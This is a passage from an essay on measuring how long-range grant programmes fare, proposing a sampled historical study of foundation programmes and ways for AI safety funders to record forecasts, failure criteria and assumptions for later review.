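Researchers could remove much of the bias by choosing which programmes to study before they know the results. For example, a historian could take the annual reports of large foundations from 1985, list every programme meant to last at least five years, and find out what happened to a random sample of 100. At 20 hours per programme and $100 an hour, the study would cost $200,000. It would show how often long-range programmes disappear without anyone writing about them.

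AI safety funders could also start keeping better records of their own. Before approving the $2 million doctoral programme, a funder could write down its estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives before the first students finish and the chance that their methods will still apply to new models. It should also record what it would count as failure and what it would have funded instead.

A larger study could test whether grants for general skills stay useful more often than grants for one technique when their forecasts fail. Suppose 60% of the general grants do, compared with 40% of the others. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 100 grants of each kind, all with failed forecasts. Few funders make enough long-range grants to do this alone, but several could agree to ask the same questions and share the answers.

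AI safety funders wouldn't have to wait 20 years for results. A funder making a grant in 2027 might assume that AI companies will still sell outsiders access to their best models, or that researchers will still be able to read a model's written reasoning. By 2029 the funder will know whether assumptions like these have held. If some have not, an independent reviewer can check whether the work is still useful.
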